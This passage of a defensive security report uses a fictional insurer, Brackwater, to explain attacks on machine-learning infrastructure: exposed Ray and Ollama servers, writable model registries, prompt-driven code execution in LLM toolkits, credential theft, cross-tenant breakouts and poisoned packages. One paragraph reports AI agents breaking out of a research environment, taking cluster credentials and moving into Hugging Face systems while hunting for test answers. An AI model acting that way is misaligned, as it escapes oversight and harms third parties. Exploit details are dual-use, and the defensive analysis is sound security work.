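| Censys | March 2024 | Reachable Ray dashboards | 315 |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Reachable Ray servers, some of them decoys | over 200,000 |
| Cisco Talos, cited by insecurestack | September 2025 | Reachable Ollama servers | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Reachable Ollama servers | 21,100 |
| Censys | September 2025 | The same, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
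| Censys | September 2025 | Ollama servers that answered a question | 1,500 |
| SentinelOne | 293 days of scans | Ollama servers reachable at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 12,000 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Reachable Ollama servers | over 25,000 |
| Marr | 2026 | Ollama servers with no login, out of 5,200 reachable | 1,652 |

None of these rows shows how many servers were attacked. The evidence of attacks on Ollama comes from individual cases, such as the hacking tool, and from decoys like Pillar Security's, which received visitors within hours of a scan.

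### Open container registries

Trend Micro's survey of container registries, the one in ATLAS, is older than most of these counts and seems to date from 2024. *Silent Sabotage*, by Oliveira and Fiser, gives the exact number of registries without a login as 8,817, which Trend Micro says was twice the number it saw in 2023.

One study counted 6,259 open container registries, or 71% of the total, as writable. The figure was inferred from how the servers responded to different kinds of request, without uploading anything, so it could be somewhat off. An independent researcher had earlier tried uploading harmless containers to 4,569 open registries and succeeded with 3,719, or 81%. The two results are close enough to suggest that most open registries of that period were writable.

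Oliveira and Fiser examined 3,579 registries in detail and found 1,453 different AI models inside the containers. Some belonged to companies that sell camera systems to cities, with models for recognising faces and spotting traffic offences. Almost half of the 1,453 models were in a format called ONNX, which has no built-in signature to show whether somebody has altered the file. In a laboratory copy of such a system, the researchers took a model out of a container, changed it and put the container back.

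If Brackwater's registry were open and writable, a stranger could alter the claims model so that it misread one kind of injury and worked normally otherwise. This would be subtler than planting a program that gave them access to Brackwater's systems, and the company's engineers could spend weeks looking for the fault in their own training data.

Oliveira and Fiser recommend requiring a login on every registry, even those used only for testing, and signing the models. They reported no case of an attacker changing a model in one of these registries, but such a change would be hard to see from outside, and the survey was not designed to find one.

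## Software flaws that let outsiders run code on model servers

Brackwater can close its training cluster to the internet, but it has to keep its web application open because insurers upload their forms there. If a flaw in the code lets an outsider run a program on the application's server, that program usually gets the same permissions as the application. It could read the claims as they pass through and copy the API key for the hosted model service.

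### Data that can contain programs

To save an object to disk or send it to another machine, a program turns it into a string of bytes, and the receiving program rebuilds the object from those bytes. Some formats hold only numbers and text, but Python, the language of most machine learning software, has a format called pickle that stores instructions for rebuilding the object. Those instructions can call almost any function on the machine, so loading a pickle file from a stranger can run whatever code the stranger put in it.

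Attackers can use malicious model files to run code, and smaller files carry the same risk. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. When LangChain loaded a saved prompt from a file, it ran part of the file as code, which few people would expect.

### Text that reaches an interpreter

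Language models are better at writing a program to add a column of figures than at doing the arithmetic themselves, so many applications ask the model for a program and run whatever it returns in an interpreter, which executes text as code. An outsider who can influence the model's output can then influence what the server runs. Web developers made a similar mistake decades ago when they pasted visitors' text into database queries.

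An application's code interpreter is sometimes hard to spot. Many applications build prompts from templates, which are texts with blanks to fill in, and some template systems include a small programming language. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) cites spacy-llm, a toolkit in which an attacker could run code through a template.

Flaws can also occur in the code that reads a model's output. When a model wants to use a tool, it writes a request as text, and the server converts the text into values. If the server does this by running the text as code, anyone who can steer the model's output can run code on the server. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a remote code execution flaw in vLLM, the inference server that Brackwater uses. The flaw affected the code that reads tool requests from Qwen3-Coder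 models.

### Trust between server processes

In a large model server, one program takes requests and others run parts of the model, often on different machines. Developers tend to assume that only their own programs can send messages to each other, so the receiving program doesn't check who sent them. If the messages contain pickled objects, anyone who can deliver one can run code on the machine that receives it.

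vLLM's internal traffic depends on the same trust. On an isolated network, the weakness mainly helps an intruder who already controls one machine take over the others. Outsiders can also use it to get in if an operator exposes the internal connection to the internet.

### Requests made on an attacker's behalf

Many AI applications fetch content for their users, such as a web page to summarise or an image to describe. If users can choose the address, they may choose one that only the server can reach. This is server-side request forgery, and SecuRing's *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs* lists it among the old web flaws that still apply to language model applications.

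Suppose Brackwater lets insurers submit a link to a form instead of uploading it. Someone submits the address of a machine on Brackwater's private network, and the web application connects to it. The firewall allows the connection because it comes from inside the network.

Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make a server send requests to internal services. It doesn't run code by itself, but it does harm if the response comes back to the attacker or if the internal service acts on the request. A Ray cluster with no login acts on the requests it receives, so an attacker who could also control the contents of the request might be able to start a job on it. The metadata service is also an attractive target because it returns the machine's credentials.

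### How often each kind appears

Shifat and colleagues collected 295 security advisories that mention language model components, which GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. An advisory is a public notice of a flaw and the versions it affects. These were the most frequent labels (an advisory can have more than one):

| Label | Times used |
|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 |
| Unsafe loading of data | 22 |
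| Command injection | 22 |
| Operating system command injection | 19 |
| Running a script in another user's browser | 19 |
| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 18 |

Interpreter flaws are the most common label in the advisories, closely followed by unsafe loading. Server-side request forgery is not among the ten most common labels, the tenth of which appeared 11 times. The counts depend partly on what researchers chose to look for, and 35 of the advisories concern software that has little to do with language models.

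Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding mistake specific to language models. Of 100 randomly sampled advisories that they read in detail, 18 involved prompt injection. In most cases, then, an attacker could ignore the model and attack the surrounding software as they would any other program. This is fairly good news for defenders, because existing methods for finding and fixing such mistakes still work.

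### What LLMSmith found

Liu and colleagues used a program they called LLMSmith to search systematically for interpreter flaws. It starts from the Python functions that run text as code or as a system command, then traces the calls to each one backward until it reaches something an application developer would use directly. For 11 toolkits this took less than a minute and produced 51 chains of calls. The researchers checked the chains by hand and found that 44 could let an outsider run code.

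Of the 20 flaws found, 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. Seventeen could be exploited with only a prompt. Auto-GPT was the only toolkit with no flaws, because it ran the model's code inside a separate container, although other researchers had earlier found a way out of it.

A flaw in a toolkit matters only if people build on the affected part, so the researchers also tested public applications. They searched GitHub for projects that used six of the risky functions, then searched directories of AI applications for similar descriptions. They found 24 applications with public source code and 27 without.

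A language model may claim to have run a program when it has only guessed the answer. To rule this out, the researchers asked each application questions such as the hash of a random string, a scrambled value that a model can't work out in its head. Twenty applications passed, which suggested that they really ran code. The researchers then attacked the applications with prompts:

| Outcome | Applications |
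|---|---|
| The researchers ran code on the server | 16 |
| They altered a database query | 1 |
| The application malfunctioned | 13 |
| It had no ability to run code | 10 |
| It restricted what users could ask | 3 |
| It ran the code somewhere safe | 2 |
| Other or unknown reasons | 6 |

An attacker could have kept control of 14 of the 16 servers and gained administrator rights on four. Most such applications store an OpenAI key in the server's settings, so an attacker could often have stolen one.

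The attacks succeeded against a third of the applications tested. That rate can't be applied to all language model applications, because the researchers looked for ones likely to have the flaws, and many were experiments that nobody maintained. The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with public code and only 3 of the 27 others. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to being able to read the code. Selection probably explains some of it too, since they chose the first group because its code contained the risky functions and the second only because the descriptions sounded similar.

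The two applications that ran code safely sent it back to run in the visitor's browser, where an attacker could harm only their own computer. This removes the problem, but the first page load is slow and many code libraries don't work in the browser.

Filters were less effective. PandasAI, a toolkit for asking questions about tables of data, had a filter meant to block dangerous functions, but the researchers bypassed it. They also bypassed a fix for an earlier flaw in LlamaIndex, another toolkit.

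### The Semantic Kernel flaw

Three years later, Microsoft's researchers found the same weakness in Semantic Kernel, the company's free toolkit for building AI agents. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated the flaw, CVE-2026-26030, with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed "Paris" to a search function, which inserted the word into a line of Python and ran that line to select the matching hotels. A prompt could make the model pass code instead of a city name, and the function would run it.

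To guard against this, Semantic Kernel checked the line against a list of forbidden names and removed Python's usual built-in functions before running it. But Python code can reach the same function in many ways, and the researchers found one that used no forbidden name. With a single prompt, they then opened the calculator on the machine running the agent, a common, harmless way to prove that an attacker could have started any program.

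The fix mostly replaces the list of forbidden names with a short list of permitted harmless operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and the toolkit now rejects everything else. This is safer because an omission from the new list breaks a legitimate search, which somebody will report, while an omission from a list of forbidden names leaves an opening for attackers. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package contains the fix, and users don't have to rewrite their agents.

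Microsoft described a second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in the toolkit's version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Agents could run code in an isolated cloud container, and a helper function copied files from the container to the agent's machine. A developer had accidentally listed this function among the tools the model could use, so a prompt could make the model copy a harmful file to a place where the machine would later run it. Version 1.71.0 no longer lets the model call the function.

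Microsoft concludes that "your LLM is not a security boundary" and that developers should treat any value a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. The advice applies beyond Semantic Kernel. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, a tool for trying out agents, that could let an untrusted web page run code on the agent's machine.

### A Ray flaw that bypassed the firewall

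Microsoft's own researchers found the Semantic Kernel flaws, but attackers have used other flaws against real systems. One is CVE-2025-62593, which let an attacker use a malicious web page to reach Ray, even on a private network, through the browser of someone inside that network.

Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where it accepts connections only from the laptop itself, including those made by its browser. Browsers normally stop a web page from communicating with services that don't belong to its site, but a technique called DNS rebinding gets around this rule. The attacker's site changes the network address behind its own name to that of the visitor's machine, and the browser still treats the attacker's site and the machine as one site.

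Ray's developers had tried to block attacks from browsers by rejecting any request whose User-Agent header identified it as coming from one. According to OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), which reproduces Ray's advisory, a web page in Firefox or Safari can change that header. Chrome was safe only because a bug kept it from following the web standard that allows this. If a developer opened a malicious page in either of the other browsers, or an ordinary page carrying a malicious advertisement, the attacker could run a program on the developer's machine. The same attack worked on Ray clusters elsewhere on the developer's company network.

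Ray's developers published the advisory and released the fix on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have used. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop running it.

### Langflow

Langflow, a free tool for building AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen, has repeatedly had flaws that let outsiders run code. Liu and colleagues found in a 2023 study that a request to its programming interface could do this. CISA listed a Langflow flaw as exploited in May 2025, and two more came to light in 2026. Langflow is meant to run what its users build, so each fix blocks one route to that feature without removing it.

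The first of the 2026 flaws, CVE-2026-33017, was in a function that let people use a public workflow without logging in. Visitors were supposed to run the workflow that its owner had built, but the server also accepted workflows sent by visitors and ran any Python code in them with no isolation.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on a set of decoy Langflow servers came 20 hours after the flaw's advisory appeared on 17 March. Nobody had published working attack code, so the attackers had probably written theirs from the advisory. The earliest ones only checked that the flaw worked. About 25 hours after the advisory, another attacker began copying the server's settings, where Langflow users typically keep database passwords and keys for cloud and AI services.

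Sysdig saw attacks from six network addresses in the first 48 hours. Four probably belonged to one operator, and the other two shared a server for receiving stolen data, so there were likely two or three attackers.

The later flaw, CVE-2026-9198, also let attackers run code without logging in, by combining several functions of Langflow's programming interface. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 4 August.

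### From disclosure to first attack

The known gaps between disclosure and attack vary enormously, partly because they measure different events.

| Flaw | Gap after disclosure | What marks the end of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's job service (CVE-2023-48022) | 12 weeks before disclosure | Oldest trace of an attack |
| PraisonAI, a toolkit for AI agents | 3 hours 44 minutes | A scanner probing a decoy |
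| Langflow (CVE-2026-33017) | 20 hours | First attack on a decoy |
| Ray through the browser (CVE-2025-62593) | at most 264 days | CISA's listing |

The PraisonAI figure comes from SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave*, which reports an observation by Sysdig. A probe shows that someone was looking, not that they broke in. The Langflow figure could overstate the gap, because Sysdig set up its decoys after the advisory came out and attackers may have reached real servers first. The nine months for the browser flaw in Ray is only an upper limit, because CISA lists a flaw once it has evidence of attacks, which may have begun earlier.

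Sysdig says organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a fix, while attacks on Langflow began 20 hours after the flaw was disclosed. It also cites Zero Day Clock, a project that found that the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. Sysdig has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells software that detects attacks in progress. The Zero Day Clock median also covers only flaws that attackers used, and they never use most flaws. Even so, monthly patching probably could not have protected an exposed Langflow server in March.

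Old flaws stay useful as well. The intruders in the first LLMjacking case entered in 2024 through a flaw catalogued in 2021.

### Why severity scores mislead

Published flaws usually have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The base score describes the flaw regardless of where the software is installed. The Semantic Kernel flaw scored the maximum of 10, according to MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026). But an attacker could exploit it only by feeding text to an agent that used one particular search function with its default settings.

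High scores are also too common to help much in deciding what to fix first. About two thirds of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected were rated critical or high. A score may also be missing. A bulletin from SANS, a security training organisation, listed the August Langflow flaw with a score of 0 while noting that CISA had listed it as exploited. The zero presumably meant that nobody had entered a score yet, but a team that sorts its work by score would have put the flaw last.

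In June, CISA (2026) changed its rules to have federal agencies fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. Risk depends on whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. But evidence that attackers are using a flaw can come late. Sysdig noted a day after attacks on its decoys began that CISA had not yet listed the March Langflow flaw as exploited.

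A company the size of Brackwater can get most of the way by asking who can reach the service, whether they need a login and what the machine may do. Suppose it learns of three flaws on the same morning:

| Flaw | Score | Who can reach it | Login needed | What the machine may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel, in a test agent | 10 | Two engineers | Yes | Read a list of hotels |
| Ray, on a data scientist's laptop | 9.4 | Any website she visits | No | Write to the container registry |
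| Link fetching, in the web application | 7 | Every insurer | Yes | Use the hosted model key and reach the inference server |

The laptop should come first and the test agent last, despite its score of 10. The order of the other two is also less obvious than it looks. A scan of Brackwater's network from outside would find the web application but miss the laptop, because nothing on the laptop answers connections from the internet, so somebody has to know that she runs Ray there.

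Brackwater can settle the last column before anyone discovers a flaw. It may not be able to update every copy of Ray within 20 hours of an advisory, particularly one published on a Friday evening. But it can remove the registry key from the laptop in a few minutes on any day, which would leave one less thing to steal for an intruder who got in through the browser.

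## Credentials available inside a compromised machine or container

An intruder who gets a program running on one of Brackwater's machines, through an open service or a software flaw, controls only that machine at first. But the machine reads claims, fetches containers and calls the hosted model service unattended, so it must be able to get the credentials for those tasks without an engineer entering a password.

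Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion that began when a malicious dataset ran code on a worker, a program that processes uploaded datasets. The intruder then gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes an intrusion in which, on 9 July, the intruder got a worker to return its source code and environment variables, which contained credentials. This information helped the intruder design a second upload that ran code on the workers. Thirteen hours later the intruder had administrator rights on several clusters. The system running the containers had no rule against containers that request control of their host machine.

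Hugging Face contained the attack on 13 July. It revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept. The intruder was a swarm of AI agents. OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own models, which had broken out of a research environment and were looking for the answers to a test. The agents worked fast, but a person could have followed the same route.

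### Where the credentials are

Credentials collect in several places on a machine learning system, usually because they save somebody work:

| Place | Example at Brackwater | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The web application's key for the hosted model service | The application reads its settings when it starts |
| Configuration files | The registry key on a data scientist's laptop | Tools save a login so that nobody has to type it again |
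| Command history | A key typed as part of a command | The machine records commands so that people can repeat them |
| Cluster service token | A token that lets a container send requests to the system running the cluster | Kubernetes puts one in each container unless told not to |
| Program memory | Any key or token in current use | A program can't present a credential without holding it |
| Metadata service | The inference server's role token | The cloud provider supplies it on request |

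Storing a key in an environment variable avoids saving it in the application's folder, but a program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts. If a flaw lets an outsider start a program from Brackwater's web application, that program receives the key without searching for it.

Companies can keep keys in a secret manager, a service that stores them encrypted and releases them to approved programs. This keeps keys out of notebooks and old containers, but an intruder who controls an approved program can still fetch them using that program's permissions.

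A cluster service token's usefulness to an attacker depends on its permissions. A token that can read the cluster's stored secrets may give access to everything else on the cluster, while one that can only report its container's status is almost useless. A container that only runs a model seldom needs a token, so the operator can usually leave it out.

### Tokens read from memory

Encrypting a stored credential protects it until a program uses it. In *AIKatz*, Kupchik (2025) explains how he took tokens from the memory of desktop chat applications. This attack is the Lumia case in ATLAS (AML.CS0036). The desktop versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot are all built on Chromium, the open-source code behind the Chrome browser. Chromium runs as several processes. Its storage process doesn't let other programs read its memory, but its network process has few restrictions.

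Nearly any token in a chat application's memory is useful to a thief because the application connects to one service, whereas a browser holds tokens for dozens of websites and the thief has to work out which ones matter.

Kupchik could use a token to read or delete conversations, or to use up the account's message allowance so that the user couldn't continue. By adding instructions to a conversation in progress, he made Copilot give the opposite of the answer requested. ChatGPT and Claude can remember things between conversations, so a planted instruction could affect later chats too. Copilot's application connects to SharePoint and OneDrive, where companies keep documents, and Kupchik notes that an attacker could take the tokens for those as well.

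The three makers dismissed the report as informational, but Microsoft offered to reconsider if Kupchik could show an attack that crossed from one user to another. OpenAI decided that the weakness might lie in the design of Windows and so was Microsoft's to fix.

Kupchik then found a case closer to Microsoft's condition. On a shared computer, one user could under some circumstances get code loaded into another user's copy of Claude. An Intel graphics driver caused the problem, not Anthropic's code. Intel had known about it since December 2023 and gave no date for a fix.

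The makers could still make the tokens harder to steal. Kupchik published a short program that tightens the permissions on an application's memory, and it stopped him from reading ChatGPT's memory. An intruder with administrator rights could undo the change. Lumia Security later extended the approach to Google's Antigravity, a coding tool.

Okta found that most tokens of one common type in its searches lasted from a few minutes to an hour. This limits the damage from a stolen token only partly, because applications use a longer-lived token to get new ones, and malware can steal that too.

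### How a machine gets its role's credentials

AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes two versions of the metadata service. In the original one, a program on Brackwater's inference server gets its role's credentials like this:

1. The program asks the service which role the machine has. The service's address works only from inside the machine.
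2. The service returns the name of the role.
3. The program asks for that role's credentials and receives a temporary set with an expiry time.
4. The program uses them to sign its requests to the model store.
5. Shortly before they expire, the program asks for a new set.

The program never has to prove anything, because the service treats any request from the machine as coming from software the owner wanted there.

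Server-side request forgery breaks that assumption. If an outsider submitted the metadata service's address in place of a link to a form, Brackwater's web application would make the request from the right machine, receive the role's credentials and perhaps return them as the contents of the form. The outsider could normally use the credentials from their own computer, and could submit the link again when the credentials expired.

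### What the session-based version stops

In 2019 AWS introduced a second version of the service, IMDSv2, which requires a program to open a session before it requests anything else. The program opens the session with a PUT request, a type normally used to store data on a server. The service returns a secret session token that works only on that machine and for up to six hours. The program must include the token in every later request for the role's name or credentials.

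This stops most outsiders, because they rarely control the whole request. AWS designed the change around four kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | How an outsider's request gets in | What usually stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A badly configured web application firewall | The firewall passes the request to an internal address | Such firewalls very rarely pass on PUT requests |
| An open reverse proxy | The proxy passes the request on and adds the sender's address | The service refuses to open a session if that address is in the request |
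| Server-side request forgery | The application makes the request itself | The outsider can often choose the address but not the type of request, and has no session token |
| A machine set up by mistake as an open router | The machine forwards traffic from outside | The reply containing the session token can't leave the machine |

The last of these protections uses a counter in each network packet. Every machine that forwards the packet reduces the counter by one and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. An ordinary packet might start at 64, which is enough to cross the internet. The packet containing the session token starts at 1 by default. A program on the machine can receive it without forwarding, but if the machine tries to forward it, the counter drops to zero and the machine discards the packet.

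AWS considered a simpler defence, requiring a fixed header in every request, but found that many server-side request forgery flaws also let attackers add their own headers. By AWS's analysis, sessions block attacks through the vast majority of these flaws, but an attacker could still succeed through a flaw that gives control over every part of the request.

IMDSv2 doesn't stop an intruder who is already running code on the machine. That code can open a session just as the inference server does, and the metadata service can't distinguish the two. Brackwater could switch every machine to IMDSv2 and still lose a role's credentials to an attacker who exploited a flaw in vLLM.

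A container usually can't receive the session token at the default setting, because its traffic passes through the machine's own network software, which counts as forwarding. An operator whose containers need the metadata service may raise the counter to 2, which gives access to every container on that machine, including a hostile one. A container that shares the machine's network directly can receive the token without this change.

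The protection also disappears if the old version is still enabled. AWS left both versions enabled at launch so that existing software would keep working. InfoQ (2023) quotes AWS's advice that customers get the full benefit only after disabling the old one. AWS gives customers a count of requests to the old version, so an engineer can wait until the count stays at zero before disabling that version. During the changeover, Brackwater could also set its model store to refuse credentials issued by the old version, because AWS marks each set with the version that issued it.

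### Default permissions on notebooks and training jobs

Suppose Brackwater keeps its data in twelve storage buckets, and a training job needs to read the claims from one and write weights to another. If an engineer gives the job access to all twelve, an intruder who takes over the job can also reach the other ten, including payroll records and backups.

Cloud services sometimes granted broad permissions by default. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reported in 2025 that the quick setup for Amazon SageMaker, AWS's service for building and running models, created a role that could read and write every storage bucket in the account. Notebooks ran with that role. Write access matters as much as read access because other AWS services keep scripts and templates in storage buckets and later run them.

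Aqua's researchers tested this with a malicious model on Hugging Face. When a user imported it into SageMaker, the service automatically ran the model's code file. Hugging Face's own software has a setting that prevents such code from running, but SageMaker doesn't use it when serving a model. The code then altered scripts for AWS Glue, a data preparation service, in every Glue bucket in the account. An altered script would send the attacker a Glue job's credentials the next time the job ran it.

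The research also describes a possible scenario in which an intruder goes from Glue to administrator rights by changing a template that a highly privileged employee later uses to create resources. This depends on someone with enough permissions deploying the altered template, so a company that separates those duties would be harder to take over.

AWS replied that the services were operating as expected, but it narrowed the default permissions. It also emailed affected customers to ask them to restrict their existing roles, because the safer defaults help only people who set up the services afterwards, and a role from an abandoned experiment can stay in an account for years. Aqua found that Ray's source code gives the same full access to storage to the role that Ray creates on AWS. Ray's developers had not replied when Aqua published.

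Palo Alto Networks notes that the roles SageMaker creates can include, besides storage permissions, access to Glue and to Lambda, which runs small programs on demand.

Google's Vertex AI, a comparable service, had a similar weakness in 2026. In a test described in *Double Agents*, researchers from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 deployed an AI agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. The credentials belonged to a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can use a customer's resources. These credentials let the researchers read all data in every storage bucket in the customer's project.

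The same credentials gave the researchers access to some of Google's restricted container images, which package the software behind the agent service. The researchers also found the name of a restricted Google storage bucket, but they couldn't open it. The machine's token listed broad access to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Using that access would have required further permissions that Google doesn't grant by default, so the researchers call it a latent risk.

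The researchers wrote and deployed the hostile agent themselves. A real attacker would first have to get code into a customer's agent, for example by persuading a developer to use a ready-made one. An attacker with an employee's login might have had an easier route, because Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found in *Double Agent* that default settings in two parts of Vertex AI let users with few permissions take on the more powerful service agent roles.

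Google responded to Unit 42 by documenting how Vertex AI uses these identities and recommending that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. It also confirmed that the service agent can't change the images Google uses in production. The recommendation works, but customers have to make the change themselves. A data scientist who accepts the default may never learn that the agent has a separate identity or what that identity can read.

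### Isolation between customers on shared platforms

An intruder who breaks out of a container at Brackwater finds Brackwater's own data. On a platform that runs models for many customers, the next container may belong to another customer. These platforms also routinely run code from strangers, since a model file can contain a program. Anyone with an account can therefore start inside a container without breaking in.

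In 2024, researchers at Wiz uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2, an old open model, to Hugging Face and asked the platform to run it. The model ran their code inside a container on a shared cluster at AWS. From there they could reach the metadata service of the underlying machine, which gave them credentials for the machine's role. A default permission of that role revealed the cluster's name, which they used to get a cluster token with the machine's identity. The token let them read secrets that an attacker could have used to access other customers' models.

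Wiz found another gap in Spaces, the Hugging Face service that hosts small applications. Applications were well isolated while they ran, but the code that built them could replace any image in a container registry shared by several customers.

Wiz recommended IMDSv2 with a low hop limit, which would have kept the model's container from getting the credentials for the machine's role. It also recommended requiring a login even for internal registries. Hugging Face responded that it had resolved all the issues and had further separated the environments where models run. It kept accepting pickle files, with scans and warnings, because so many people still used them. The July 2026 intruder also moved from code in an uploaded file to the underlying machine and then to the cluster, but did so through dataset processing rather than a model.

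The container that Wiz got at Replicate, another model-hosting company, was better protected. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, it had no cluster service token and no special rights over the machine. But it shared a network with a trusted process that collected work from a queue used by many customers. The connection to the queue wasn't encrypted, so the researchers could read it. They had no password for the queue, but they could insert commands into the connection because the process had already logged in. Using a second account of their own as the victim, they intercepted a request and its answer and showed that they could change the answer.

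Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024) explained that the company had known it needed to encrypt this traffic. It thought container isolation gave it more time, and had missed that the two containers shared a network. On 2 February 2024, within a day of consulting Wiz, Replicate removed the network rights that the attack needed, and by 20 February it had encrypted internal traffic from model containers. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

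Both companies fixed their mistakes in 2024, but containers remain a weak barrier between customers who share a machine. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use GPUs. A malicious container could exploit the flaw to run code on the host machine. The security company PointGuard AI lists every version up to 1.17.7 as affected and 1.17.8 as fixed. If the operator of a shared GPU machine hadn't updated, little else would have protected one customer's model from another customer.

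Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the GPU rental industry, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. On some clusters they could read other customers' data, including data on servers that answer public requests to models, because the provider hadn't blocked traffic between customers. They also broke out of containers and virtual machines on shared servers. At one provider, several weaknesses together let one customer run code in another's environment, which they demonstrated using two of their own accounts.

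None of these attacks was new. Some relied on flaws that had been public for more than three years, and others on configuration mistakes. The tests exposed information from banks, universities, AI laboratories and one national intelligence agency. The testers verified each fix or received written confirmation of it before publishing.

They also released a program that checks a rented machine for outdated software. If Brackwater moved its training to one of these companies to save money, an engineer could run it and learn within minutes that a GPU driver needed updating. The program can't inspect the provider's storage servers, management network or monitoring pages from the customer's side, so the engineer would have to ask the provider how it separates customers on those systems.

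## Poisoned packages and models that steal credentials

An attacker can get into Brackwater's machines without breaking in if its engineers install the attacker's program. Most Python developers publish their software on PyPI, the Python Package Index. A data scientist who installs a package from it runs strangers' code with her own permissions, so that code can read her notebooks, her browser's saved logins and the registry key she borrowed.

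A package usually needs other packages, called its dependencies, and these may have dependencies of their own, so one request can install dozens. Any of them can carry the attacker's code. Some packages run code during installation and others when a program loads them. A package can also install a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the package's code runs even in programs that don't use it.

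Brackwater's build system is a better target than a laptop because it installs packages with nobody watching and holds the key for writing to the container registry. The build systems of open-source projects often hold keys for publishing packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that thieves plant malware in a popular package, collect publishing keys from the machines that install it, and use those keys to plant malware in more packages.

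### The PyTorch nightly dependency

PyTorch, the library that vLLM and much other machine learning software is built on, releases a test version every night. In December 2022 the nightly versions for Linux needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers distributed from their own server. Without needing access to PyTorch's code or accounts, a stranger registered the same name on PyPI and uploaded a copy with an extra program inside. Python's standard installer, pip, chose PyPI's copy over PyTorch's, so people who used pip to install a nightly version between 25 and 30 December got the stranger's package.

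According to PyTorch, the program copied the machine's environment variables, its list of user accounts, the user's private login keys and the first 1,000 files in the home folder. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, but a key takes up a few kilobytes at most, so the limit did little to protect keys. The program ran only if the user's code loaded torchtriton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package probably had nothing stolen.

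PyTorch's developers learned of the package on the afternoon of Friday 30 December. They renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder under the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it. The stable versions of PyTorch were not affected. The uploader later said that they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* notes that this was unverified and advises affected users to revoke their keys.

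### How thieves got the right to publish LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free tool that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface, so it often has access to API keys for several model providers. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. They had apparently stolen the publishing key through a security scanner.

The scanner was Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that many projects run automatically to look for known flaws. Aqua Security says attackers took a privileged token from Trivy's build automation in late February. Trivy's developers replaced their credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, so projects set to use an old, trusted version by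 its label received the malicious code.

LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy too. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three weaknesses in their own company's setup. The company hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version, every build step shared one environment, and the long-lived keys for publishing to PyPI and the container registries were in environment variables. Trivy could therefore read the publishing keys, though it was only supposed to check for flaws.

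On 24 March the attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. LiteLLM's current understanding is that the attackers got in through Trivy, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* attributes the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to the same group, TeamPCP.

### What the March versions took, and from whom

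The first compromised version, 1.82.7, had the malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway, which companies run as a central server for model requests. The second, 1.82.8, added a startup file, so the code ran whenever Python started. The code searched for environment variables, private login keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

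Because of a bug, the attackers' startup file launched another copy of Python, which read the same file and launched another. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer found the file after his computer ran out of memory and froze. He published his findings, and the news spread within the hour. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on longer.

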